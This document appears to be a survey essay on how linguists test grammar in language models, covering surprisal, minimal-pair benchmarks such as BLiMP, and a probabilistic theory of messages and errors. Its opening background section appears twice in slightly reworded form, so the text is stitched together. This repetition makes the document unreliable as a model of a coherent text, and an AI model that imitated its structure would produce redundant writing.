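# Finding linguistic structure in large language models: corpus analysis, syntactic tests and causal interventions

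## Background: how language models assign probabilities and what linguists mean by grammar

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large body of examples. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. These predictions determine a probability for any string of words, even one that nobody has written before. The text the model generates is mostly grammatical, even though nobody gives it rules of grammar or tells it which words are verbs. Linguists study such models to learn how much grammatical structure a system can acquire from text alone, which bears on old disputes about what must be innate for children to learn language. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, are interested in grammar because linguists have described it in detail, which gives them specific structures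 to look for.

Experts wrote the grammar of older language-processing systems by hand, so researchers had little need to search for it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) contrasts those explicit rules and parse trees with today's neural networks, where any grammar is implicit in many numerical parameters.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

A language model predicts tokens, drawn from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones consist of several tokens that need not be meaningful parts of the word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose tokenizer splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

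In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the token that does follow, then adjusts the parameters so that the error would be smaller for the same context. The predictions are no better than chance at first but become good after a very large number of these steps.

Multiplying the predictions for successive words gives the probability of the whole string, by the chain rule of probability:

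p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. These products become tiny very quickly, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero, and the less expected a word is, the higher its surprisal. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the word was half as probable. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities (invented here to keep the arithmetic easy):

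| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| keys | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| are | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| is (instead of "are") | 1/512 | 9 bits |

The surprisals for "The keys are" add up to 17 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 131,072. For "The keys is" they add up to 23 bits, or 1 in 8,388,608. The two strings share their first two words, so the 6-bit difference comes entirely from the verb, and the model assigns "are" 64 times the probability of "is". Most tests of grammar in this field use this kind of subtraction. When a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Some papers, including *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), use natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the comparison.

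Surprisal goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) recounts how John Hale and Roger Levy turned it into a theory of human reading, in which words with higher surprisal are harder to process. Language models provide a surprisal for every word of any text, which is one reason psycholinguists adopted them so readily.

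### Kinds of model

A left-to-right model, also called causal or autoregressive, predicts each token only from the tokens before it. The GPT models are of this type. A masked model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, receives the whole sentence with one or more tokens blanked out and predicts them. If the blank is the verb in "The keys to the cabinet __ on the table", BERT's prediction can also depend on "on the table", whereas a GPT model's prediction depends only on "The keys to the cabinet".

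The chain rule applies directly to left-to-right models but does not apply to masked ones, because they predict each token from the words on both sides of it. To score a sentence with BERT, researchers usually mask each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the original tokens. The sum is a usable score, but it is not the log of a true string probability. Jumelet works mostly with left-to-right models, partly because people also process sentences from beginning to end.

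Language models can also be either base models or instruction-trained models. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate what text is likely to contain. To make a product such as ChatGPT, developers train a base model further, first on examples of tasks with good answers (instruction tuning) and then with human ratings of its outputs as a reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback). After this training, the model's probabilities also depend on which answers the developers rewarded, so base models are better suited to studying what a system can learn from text.

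### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. Many early experiments on grammar used an older type of network, the recurrent network, particularly a variety called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and compresses all the words so far into a single state. A transformer keeps a separate state for each token and can use all the earlier states directly. Millière notes that transformers did much better than LSTMs on several tests that were difficult for LSTMs, so the type of network matters when reading older results.

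A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the description that most interpretability work now uses. On their account each token has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as the token's embedding and goes up through all the layers. The components of each layer take their input from the stream and add their output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* writes the step for layer ℓ, apart from some rescaling that can be left out here, as

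h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer, h_ℓ₋₁ the stream before it, and h′_ℓ the stream once the attention output is in.

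## Background: how language models assign probabilities and what linguists mean by grammar

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large body of examples. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. These predictions determine a probability for any string of words, including strings nobody has written. The text a model generates is mostly grammatical, even though nobody gives it rules of grammar or labels the verbs in its examples. Linguists study such models to learn how much grammatical structure a system can acquire from text alone, which bears on old disputes about what children must already know to learn a language. Interpretability researchers, who examine the inner workings of neural networks, study grammar because linguists have described it in detail, which gives the researchers something definite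 to look for.

Experts wrote down the grammar used in older language-processing systems, so nobody had to search for it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) contrasts those explicit rules and parse trees with present-day networks, where any grammar is implicit in many numerical parameters.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

A language model predicts tokens, which come from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces that may not correspond to meaningful parts of the word. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

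In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the token that does follow, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error for that context. The predictions start no better than chance and improve over a very large number of these steps.

Multiplying the predictions for successive words gives the probability of the whole string, by the chain rule of probability:

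p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. These products become tiny very quickly, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero, and the less expected a word is, the higher its surprisal. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the word was half as probable. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities (invented here to keep the arithmetic easy):

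| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| keys | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| are | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| is (instead of "are") | 1/512 | 9 bits |

The surprisals for "The keys are" add up to 17 bits, a probability of 1 in 131,072. For "The keys is" they add up to 23 bits, or 1 in 8,388,608. The strings share their first two words, so the 6-bit difference comes entirely from the verb, where the model makes "are" 64 times as probable as "is". Many tests of grammar in this field use this kind of subtraction. When a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Some papers, including *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), use natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the comparison.

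Surprisal goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) describes how John Hale and Roger Levy later used it in psychology, in a theory of human comprehension which holds that words with higher surprisal are harder to process. Language models are convenient for testing that theory because they can compute the surprisal of every word in a text.

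### Kinds of model

A left-to-right model, also called a causal or autoregressive model, predicts each token only from the tokens before it. The GPT series is of this type. A masked model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, receives the whole sentence with one or more tokens blanked out and predicts the missing tokens. If the verb is blanked out in "The keys to the cabinet __ on the table", BERT can use "on the table" to predict it, whereas a GPT model can use only "The keys to the cabinet".

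The chain rule applies directly to left-to-right models, but it does not apply to masked models, because they predict each token from the words around it. To score a sentence with BERT, researchers usually mask each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the masked tokens. The sum is a usable score, but it is not the logarithm of a true string probability. Jumelet works mostly with left-to-right models, partly because people also process sentences incrementally.

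A base model is trained only to predict text. To turn one into a product such as ChatGPT, developers train it further on examples of tasks with good answers (instruction tuning) and use human ratings of its outputs as a reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A base model's probabilities estimate what text is likely to contain, but after this further training they also depend on the example answers and human ratings. Base models therefore give clearer evidence about what a system can learn from text.

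### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Many early experiments on grammar used an older type of network, the recurrent network, particularly a variety called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and compresses everything so far into a single state, whereas a transformer keeps a separate state for each token and can use the earlier ones directly. This difference matters when interpreting older results, since Millière notes that transformers did much better on several tests where LSTMs had done poorly.

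A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Much interpretability work follows a description from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. On this description each token has a residual stream, a running vector that starts out as the token's own vector and continues up through all the layers. The components of each layer take their input from the stream and add their output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the step for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

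h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ−1) is the stream before the layer, h(ℓ) the stream after it, and h′(ℓ) the stream once the attention output is in.

The "Attn" term stands for the layer's attention heads. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point, mixes information from their vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current stream. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. The "MLP" term stands for a multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. Information can therefore pass from one token to another only through attention heads. After "The keys to the cabinet", a left-to-right model predicts the verb from the stream at "cabinet", a singular noun. For the model to favor "are", some head must have carried the information that "keys" is plural to that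 stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Later layers work only with the vectors they receive from earlier layers, so an experimenter can replace one vector, at one layer and one position, and measure how the prediction changes.

### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

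In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. These belong to performance, so a theory of competence leaves them out, along with limits of memory and attention. A grammar in Chomsky's sense is a theory of competence, stated as an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences.

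Grammaticality belongs with competence. A string is grammatical if it conforms to the rules, as a theory states them. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to speakers, which depends on more than grammar. Chomsky gives a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The rules for relative clauses allow it (the students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man), but most people can't follow it. Conversely, speakers often accept "The key to the cabinets are missing", which is ungrammatical because the verb should be "is".

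Nobody can observe grammaticality directly. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) point out in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* that it is a theoretical notion, and that the main evidence for it is how speakers judge sentences. In their large rating experiments, these judgments were graded, with many sentences falling between good and bad. Lau and colleagues argue from this that competence may itself be probabilistic. They also grant that a grammar with a sharp boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, combined with a good enough theory of processing, might produce the same ratings. The choice between these accounts remains open.

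Probability is a third notion. The standard argument for separating it from grammar predates the other distinctions and comes from Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), in a passage that Mark Liberman reprints in Language Log's *Furious sleeping continues* (2023). "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsense, but any English speaker recognizes that only the first is grammatical, so being grammatical cannot mean being meaningful. Chomsky argued that it cannot mean being statistically likely either, because presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, and any statistical model would therefore rule out both on the same grounds.

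That last step was wrong. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, traces it to the unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has not encountered. Pereira trained a very simple model on newspaper text. The model predicts each word from the one before, using 16 hidden word classes, and it gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. The classes let a model learn that words of one kind tend to follow words of another, even if it has never encountered the particular pair.

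A sentence's probability still depends on more than its grammar. Lau and colleagues observe that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Long sentences are also generally less probable than short ones, regardless of how acceptable they are. A fixed probability cutoff cannot solve this problem. The probabilities of all sentences sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences could count as grammatical if the cutoff were 0.01, and any other positive cutoff would also admit only finitely many. Subject matter affects probability too. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one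 moon. Probability can still provide evidence about grammar when the sentences being compared are nearly matched on such factors.

None of this settles what a network trained on strings can represent internally. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, object to applying Chomsky's criticism of the simple word-sequence models of the 1950s to current models. They note that children also learn from a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that children can represent only sound patterns. Whether a model's internal structure counts as competence is a separate and harder question.

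### Four grammatical phenomena

Most of the experiments concern a few phenomena in which the form of a sentence depends on its structure and not just on neighboring words. Linguists mark an ungrammatical string with an asterisk.

In subject-verb agreement, the verb takes its number from the head of the subject phrase. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the head is "keys", so the verb is plural. A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would produce "is". Linguists call such a misleading noun an attractor, and test sentences often include one to check whether a system uses the head or the nearest noun.

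A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase (the filler) to the empty position where listeners interpret it (the gap). In "She knows what the lion devoured __ at dawn", listeners understand "what" as the object of "devoured". A gap without a filler is ungrammatical (*"She knows that the lion devoured at dawn"), and so is a filler without a gap (*"She knows what the lion devoured the gazelle at dawn"). The filler and gap can be far apart, as in "what the guide thinks the lion devoured __".

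Some structures block the link between a word such as "what" and its gap. John Robert Ross named them islands in the 1960s. English allows "What did she hear that the lion devoured __?" but not *"What did she hear the rumor that the lion devoured __?", although the meaning of the second question is clear enough. The noun phrase "the rumor that …" is an island, so "what" cannot move out of it. Linguists still dispute how much such effects come from grammar and how much from the difficulty of processing the sentence, so the distinction between grammaticality and acceptability has practical consequences here.

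Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any" that need a suitable environment, typically a negative one. "No students have ever lived here" is acceptable, but *"Most students have ever lived here" is not. According to one influential account, "ever" is acceptable where a statement about a group implies the same statement about a smaller group within it. "No students smoke" implies that no first-year students smoke, whereas "most students smoke" leaves open whether most first-year students do. The "no" must also be in the right structural position, not just earlier in the sentence, so *"The students that no teacher liked have ever lived here" is unacceptable.

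### Kinds of evidence

Corpus counts show what the text contains. Potts (2024) estimates in *Characterizing English Preposing in PP constructions* that fewer than 0.03% of sentences in literary text contain the pattern of "happy though we were", against about 12% with a restrictive relative clause. Such a low rate limits how much direct evidence of the pattern a learner can have had. Behavioral tests measure which of two matched strings a trained model favors by comparing the probabilities it gives them, but the same preference could come from a rule of grammar or from a simpler regularity in the words. Experimenters can find out what a preference depends on in the training data by removing or changing constructions in the text and training a model on the result. They can find out what produces it inside the network by changing the internal vectors while the model processes a sentence and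 observing the effect on its prediction. In probing, researchers train a separate classifier to read a property such as grammatical number off those vectors. This can show that the information is present, but not by itself that the model uses it, because, as Jumelet cautions, a probe may pick up information that plays no causal part in the prediction.

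## What string probabilities can reveal about grammar

A sentence may be improbable because it breaks a rule of grammar or because hardly anyone has reason to write it. Hu and colleagues propose a theory of how these two causes combine and use it to work out when a comparison of probabilities isolates grammar. The theory describes how people produce text, so it applies to a language model only insofar as the model's probabilities resemble those of real text.

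### Messages and errors

Suppose that a writer first settles on a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but now and then with an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. P(m) is the probability that the writer expresses m, P(g | m) is the probability that the writer follows the grammar or makes an error when expressing m, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s.

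A message here is a meaning together with a choice of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages even though they describe the same event. With this convention, each message has exactly one correct string. A string is grammatical if it is correct for some message, in which case there is exactly one such message, and ungrammatical otherwise. A grammatical string can still result from an error, as when someone means to write "The moons emerge" but writes "The moon emerges".

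Errors mostly produce strings close to the intended one. Let e be the error rate and K the number of errors that a writer could make at each step. The chance of making exactly one error is about e × (1 − e). In the theory, all K errors are equally likely, so each has a probability of about e × (1 − e) / K. Each further error multiplies the probability by another e/K, so strings with several errors are very improbable.

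### Why the message cancels in a matched pair

Nearly all the probability of a grammatical string s comes from people who meant its message m and wrote it correctly:

P(s) ≈ (1 − e) × P(m)

Nobody can produce an ungrammatical string u by following the grammar, so all its probability comes from errors. Most of it comes from single errors in expressing some nearby message m′:

P(u) ≈ (1 − e) × (e/K) × P(m′)

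Dividing the first by the second gives

P(s) / P(u) ≈ (K/e) × P(m) / P(m′)

If both strings come from the same message, the last factor is 1 and only K/e remains. For example, if e is 0.01 and K is 10, the grammatical string is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, however commonplace or bizarre the message. But if the ungrammatical string comes from a message that is 5,000 times as likely as the grammatical string's message, the ungrammatical string is five times as probable.

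This can explain why GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge". The table uses the same invented numbers, plus the assumption that people write about one moon emerging 5,000 times as often as about several.

| Grammatical string | Ungrammatical string | Likeliest message behind the ungrammatical string | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | *The moon emerge | one moon | 1,000 to 1 |
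| The moons emerge | *A moons emerge | several moons | 1,000 to 1 |
| The moons emerge | *The moon emerge | one moon | 1 to 5 |

Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair as a grammatical string and an ungrammatical one that differ by a single error and share a message, where the message must be almost certain given the ungrammatical string. The cancellation needs this strict definition, but they apply it loosely in their own example. They count the pair in the last row as minimal because one edit separates the strings. However, "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and most of its probability comes from the second. It cannot almost certainly mean one moon and also almost certainly mean several.

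The experimenter's choice of which word to change therefore matters in practice. In a set of slides, Futrell (2026) compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with *"The key to the cabinets are rusty" and reports that GPT-2 makes the grammatical sentence about 3.25 times as probable. Apart from the invented numbers behind the figure of 1,000, there are at least two possible reasons why this ratio is so much lower. First, the pair changes the subject and not the verb, so the ungrammatical sentence may come from a message about a single key. Second, a plural noun just before the verb makes this error common, whereas the theory treats all K errors as equally likely. Because some errors are more common than others in real text, a larger ratio for one construction than for another does not show that the model has learned that construction's rule better.

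### The assumptions that carry the theory

Some of the assumptions are fairly safe, for example that most sentences people write are grammatical. Another assumption is that the error rate varies less from message to message than the probability of the messages does. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with several clauses nested inside one another as a possible exception, because writers may make more errors in them.

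The assumptions about a string's neighbors are harder to satisfy. A grammatical string must not have neighbors with far more probable messages, because much of its probability would then come from errors in writing those neighbors. For an ungrammatical string, the total probability of the messages one error away must be a roughly constant multiple of the intended message's probability. "The moon emerge" violates this, and presumably so do many test sentences that are about unusual things but are worded much like sentences about ordinary ones.

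Finally, the model must have learned the distribution of text reasonably well, though the theory does not require it to represent messages or errors separately. If the model assigns higher probability to the grammatical string in well-matched pairs, its probabilities reflect a difference that comes from grammar in the text, whether or not the model has learned it as a rule.

### Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs

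Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, and for Chinese they used two models trained on Chinese text.

The theory predicts that an improbable message makes both members of a pair improbable, so their log probabilities should rise and fall together. If probability depended on grammaticality alone, all ungrammatical strings would instead have about the same probability, close to zero. The log probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages. The theory also predicts a weaker correlation for pairs that are less well matched. To test this, the researchers used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, with similar meanings close together, and sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between their vectors. The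 correlation generally fell as the distance grew. These results are only modest support for the theory, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have correlated probabilities on almost any account, and pairs share fewer words as the distance grows.

A comparison with human ratings is more informative. If people's ratings depend on how plausible the message is and how many errors the string contains, plausibility cancels within a matched pair, just as it does for probability. Only the effect of the error remains in both measures, so a pair with a large difference in log probability should also have a large difference in ratings. The English test used 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. Participants in earlier studies had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. The sentences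 in some published pairs had very different wording (one pair matches a sentence about falling apples with one about a submarine), so Hu and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the pairs, those with the largest differences in wording. Among the remaining pairs, differences in log probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages.

This correlation, too, should weaken for less well-matched pairs. It did in English, but it did not clearly do so in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs cover a narrower range of distances, that the model measuring the distances may be poorer for Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors. Dividing the Chinese pairs, 213 at most, into ten groups also leaves only about 20 for each correlation, too few to show a trend reliably. The Chinese result is therefore not evidence for or against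 the theory.

The last prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. With the numbers used above, the grammatical sentence scores higher unless the ungrammatical one's message is more than 1,000 times as likely. How often that happens depends on how widely the messages' probabilities vary. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the AUC is about 0.98. With the same grammatical penalty but a standard deviation of four powers of ten, it drops to 0.70.

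Hu and colleagues tested this in English only. The AUC was at most 0.75, while the same models assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of intact pairs. The other 20% may reflect gaps in what the models learned, or pairs whose sentences share a message less closely than their designers intended.

The theory allows for both this overlap and the fact that the same models write almost entirely grammatical text. With an error rate of 0.01, errors take up only 1% of the probability of each message, so at least 99% of sampled sentences are grammatical. But a particular ungrammatical sentence with an everyday message can still be far more probable than a particular grammatical sentence with a strange one.

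### Correcting for length and word frequency

Researchers can correct for two of the other influences on probability, sentence length and word frequency. The simplest correction divides the log probability by the number of words or tokens, N. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, also corrects for frequency. Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed it in 2012, and Lau and colleagues tested it in their work on acceptability. Its formula is

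SLOR(s) = [log p(s) − Σ log p(wᵢ)] / N

where p(s) is the model's probability for the sentence and p(wᵢ) is the overall frequency of each word, regardless of context. For example, suppose that "cat" makes up one word in 16,384 of all text and "yak" one in 4,194,304, which correspond to surprisals of 14 and 22 bits. After "I saw a", a model might give them surprisals of 8 and 16 bits. The yak is still much less expected, but the context has made each word 6 bits more expected than it is in general, so both contribute equally to SLOR. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average of this gain, which information theorists call pointwise mutual information, over all the words of the sentence.

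According to the theory, such corrections help if they reduce the variation due to messages while preserving the drop in probability caused by an error. Subtracting word frequencies should do this because sentences with a low probability under the model also tend to have many words, or rare ones. In the English tests, SLOR and the average log probability consistently separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the other scores, but neither exceeded an AUC of 0.75. They cannot correct for implausible combinations of common words. For example, "a glass of cold laptops" has the same number of words as "a glass of cold water", and "laptops" is not especially rare.

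### The objection that grammar should need no pair

Some linguists see the need for pairs as evidence against the models. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, point out that people judge sentences one at a time. Someone who reads *"The keys to the cabinet is on the table" doesn't need the correct version beside it to notice the error. On their view, a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, whatever it is compared with. If models need a comparison to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, they already show an "inherent discrepancy from humans". They also consider it a double standard to score people on single sentences and models on pairs, since this makes the models look better than they are.

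They also argue that if probability reflects knowledge of grammar, sentences above some level of surprisal should be ungrammatical and sentences below it grammatical. They tested this with published probabilities from 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on two sets of test sentences, choosing the cutoffs that classified the most sentences correctly. Even these were right for only 55% to 61% of sentences. An earlier analysis of two GPT-3 models had found 60% and 58%.

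These figures agree with the poor separation that Hu and colleagues later found. The disagreement is about what that separation implies. If the theory is right, even a model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly would have no such cutoff, because messages would still vary in probability, so the lack of one is not evidence that a model has failed to learn grammar. Hu and colleagues add that a fair test must suit the system being tested, and that language models are built to assign probabilities to text, not to judge whether it is grammatical.

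This reply answers only part of the objection. People also find some messages more plausible than others, yet they can usually set plausibility aside and recognize that a strange sentence is well formed. Minimal pairs do not test this ability, because the experimenter has already removed differences in plausibility by choosing sentences with the same message. A good score on pairs shows that grammar affects the model's probabilities, but not that the model could pick out ungrammatical sentences without this matching.

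### Possible and impossible language

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether ungrammaticality has a distinctive effect on surprisal. They argue that earlier studies could not have detected such an effect because they contained only one kind of violation. They compare this to inferring from a diner's look of disgust that a dish is too salty, which works if every bad dish in the experiment has too much salt but fails if some have too much oregano instead.

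Their experiment therefore included several kinds of violation. Each set started from an ordinary sentence, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed its last two words in four ways. They measured how much each change raised surprisal in Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b, Pythia-1b and Mistral-7b.

| Ending | Type of change | Result in all four models |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | less frequent, but fine | no significant rise |
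| water cold | ungrammatical | clear rise |
| cold tears | odd thing to want | no significant difference from the ungrammatical type |
| cold laptops | makes no sense | 3.7 to 4.2 bits above the ungrammatical type |

The nonsensical endings raised surprisal the most in every model. Leivada and colleagues reasoned that the ungrammatical endings should have done so if surprisal tracked grammar. The odd but possible endings, such as "cold tears", raised it slightly more on average than the ungrammatical ones, and in Mistral-7b that difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.054). The surprisal values for the different types also overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that probability is too blunt to serve as a proxy for grammaticality.

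This result shows that neither a high surprisal nor a large jump in surprisal is enough to identify a sentence as ungrammatical, since a detector based on either would also flag a lot of well-formed nonsense. But the result is consistent with the theory of messages and errors, which predicts that the ungrammatical endings will be less probable than the originals they match. All four models showed this on average. The theory doesn't predict that errors will raise surprisal more than nonsense does, because it doesn't limit how improbable a message can be. "Water cold" keeps the message of the original and adds an error, so the rise in surprisal reflects K/e. "Cold laptops" contains no error, but few people ever want to express its message.

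The study also tests only one kind of grammatical violation, an adjective after its noun, as a revised version acknowledges. This order is normal in Spanish, which the models may have encountered in training, so they may have assigned these sentences higher probabilities than they would assign to sentences with other violations.

### Judging single sentences from a model's internal states

A model's output probabilities may mix grammar and meaning even if its internal vectors represent them separately. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation in the vectors. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's vector at the last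 token. On sentences written by linguists, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than string probability did, without needing to compare sentences in pairs. It was worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is desirable in a measure of grammar. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the test set).

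In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether such a probe could still be relying on probability, using 25 models. Their simpler probe subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and scores new sentences along the resulting direction. In one experiment, they built the probe from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe relying on probability would have learned to score improbable sentences as more grammatical. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. In another, they tested the probe on sentences whose verbs did not fit their subjects or objects, much like the cold laptops example. Accuracy was only about one point lower than on plausible sentences.

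These results count against the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. They also answer part of the objection about pairs, because a single sentence's vector contains information about its grammaticality that is largely independent of its probability. But even in the five models where Li and Kim found the strongest signal, accuracy in classifying English sentences averaged only about 67%. The researchers also needed labeled examples to find the direction, and neither study altered the vectors to test whether the models use it when they predict words. Li and Kim leave open what determines the side on which a sentence falls, and whether the model fails to assign a structure to sentences on the ungrammatical side.

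## Minimal-pair and surprisal tests of syntax

Matching the strings in a pair removes most differences in subject matter and vocabulary, but the result of a test still depends on how researchers build the strings, which words they score and what they count as success. Different choices have led researchers to opposite conclusions about how the same model handles one construction, the parasitic gap.

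### Building the pairs

To make a minimal pair, an experimenter writes a sentence frame in which a grammatical rule applies, fills it with words and breaks the rule in a copy. One pair for subject-verb agreement is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and *"These casseroles disgusts Kayla", from the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs and covers 12 areas of grammar, including agreement, filler-gap dependencies, islands and negative polarity items. A script drew the words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, each labeled with features such as whether a verb takes an object. Twenty native speakers chose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. Their majority choice matched the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of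 the time.

Templates sometimes produce implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety, a problem that pairing does not remove. If a thousand pairs share one structure, a model may get nearly all of them right by using a regularity that holds only for that structure, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent pairs would be.

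*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from real sentences in treebanks, which are collections of text with the grammatical relations marked. A program finds a subject and its verb, then replaces the verb with another of its forms. This swap doesn't always create an error. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and 84% of plural subjects that come before their verb in the Turkish treebanks do. A pair built on the English pattern would therefore penalize a model for favoring the usual form. To avoid this, the program counts how often subjects and verbs match in each language and drops any type of agreement where the rate is significantly below 90%.

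Real sentences may also have appeared in the model's training data. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark based on ordinary text, includes a step to remove this contamination.

### Whole sentences and critical words

The simplest scoring method compares whole sentences. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, and its accuracy is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

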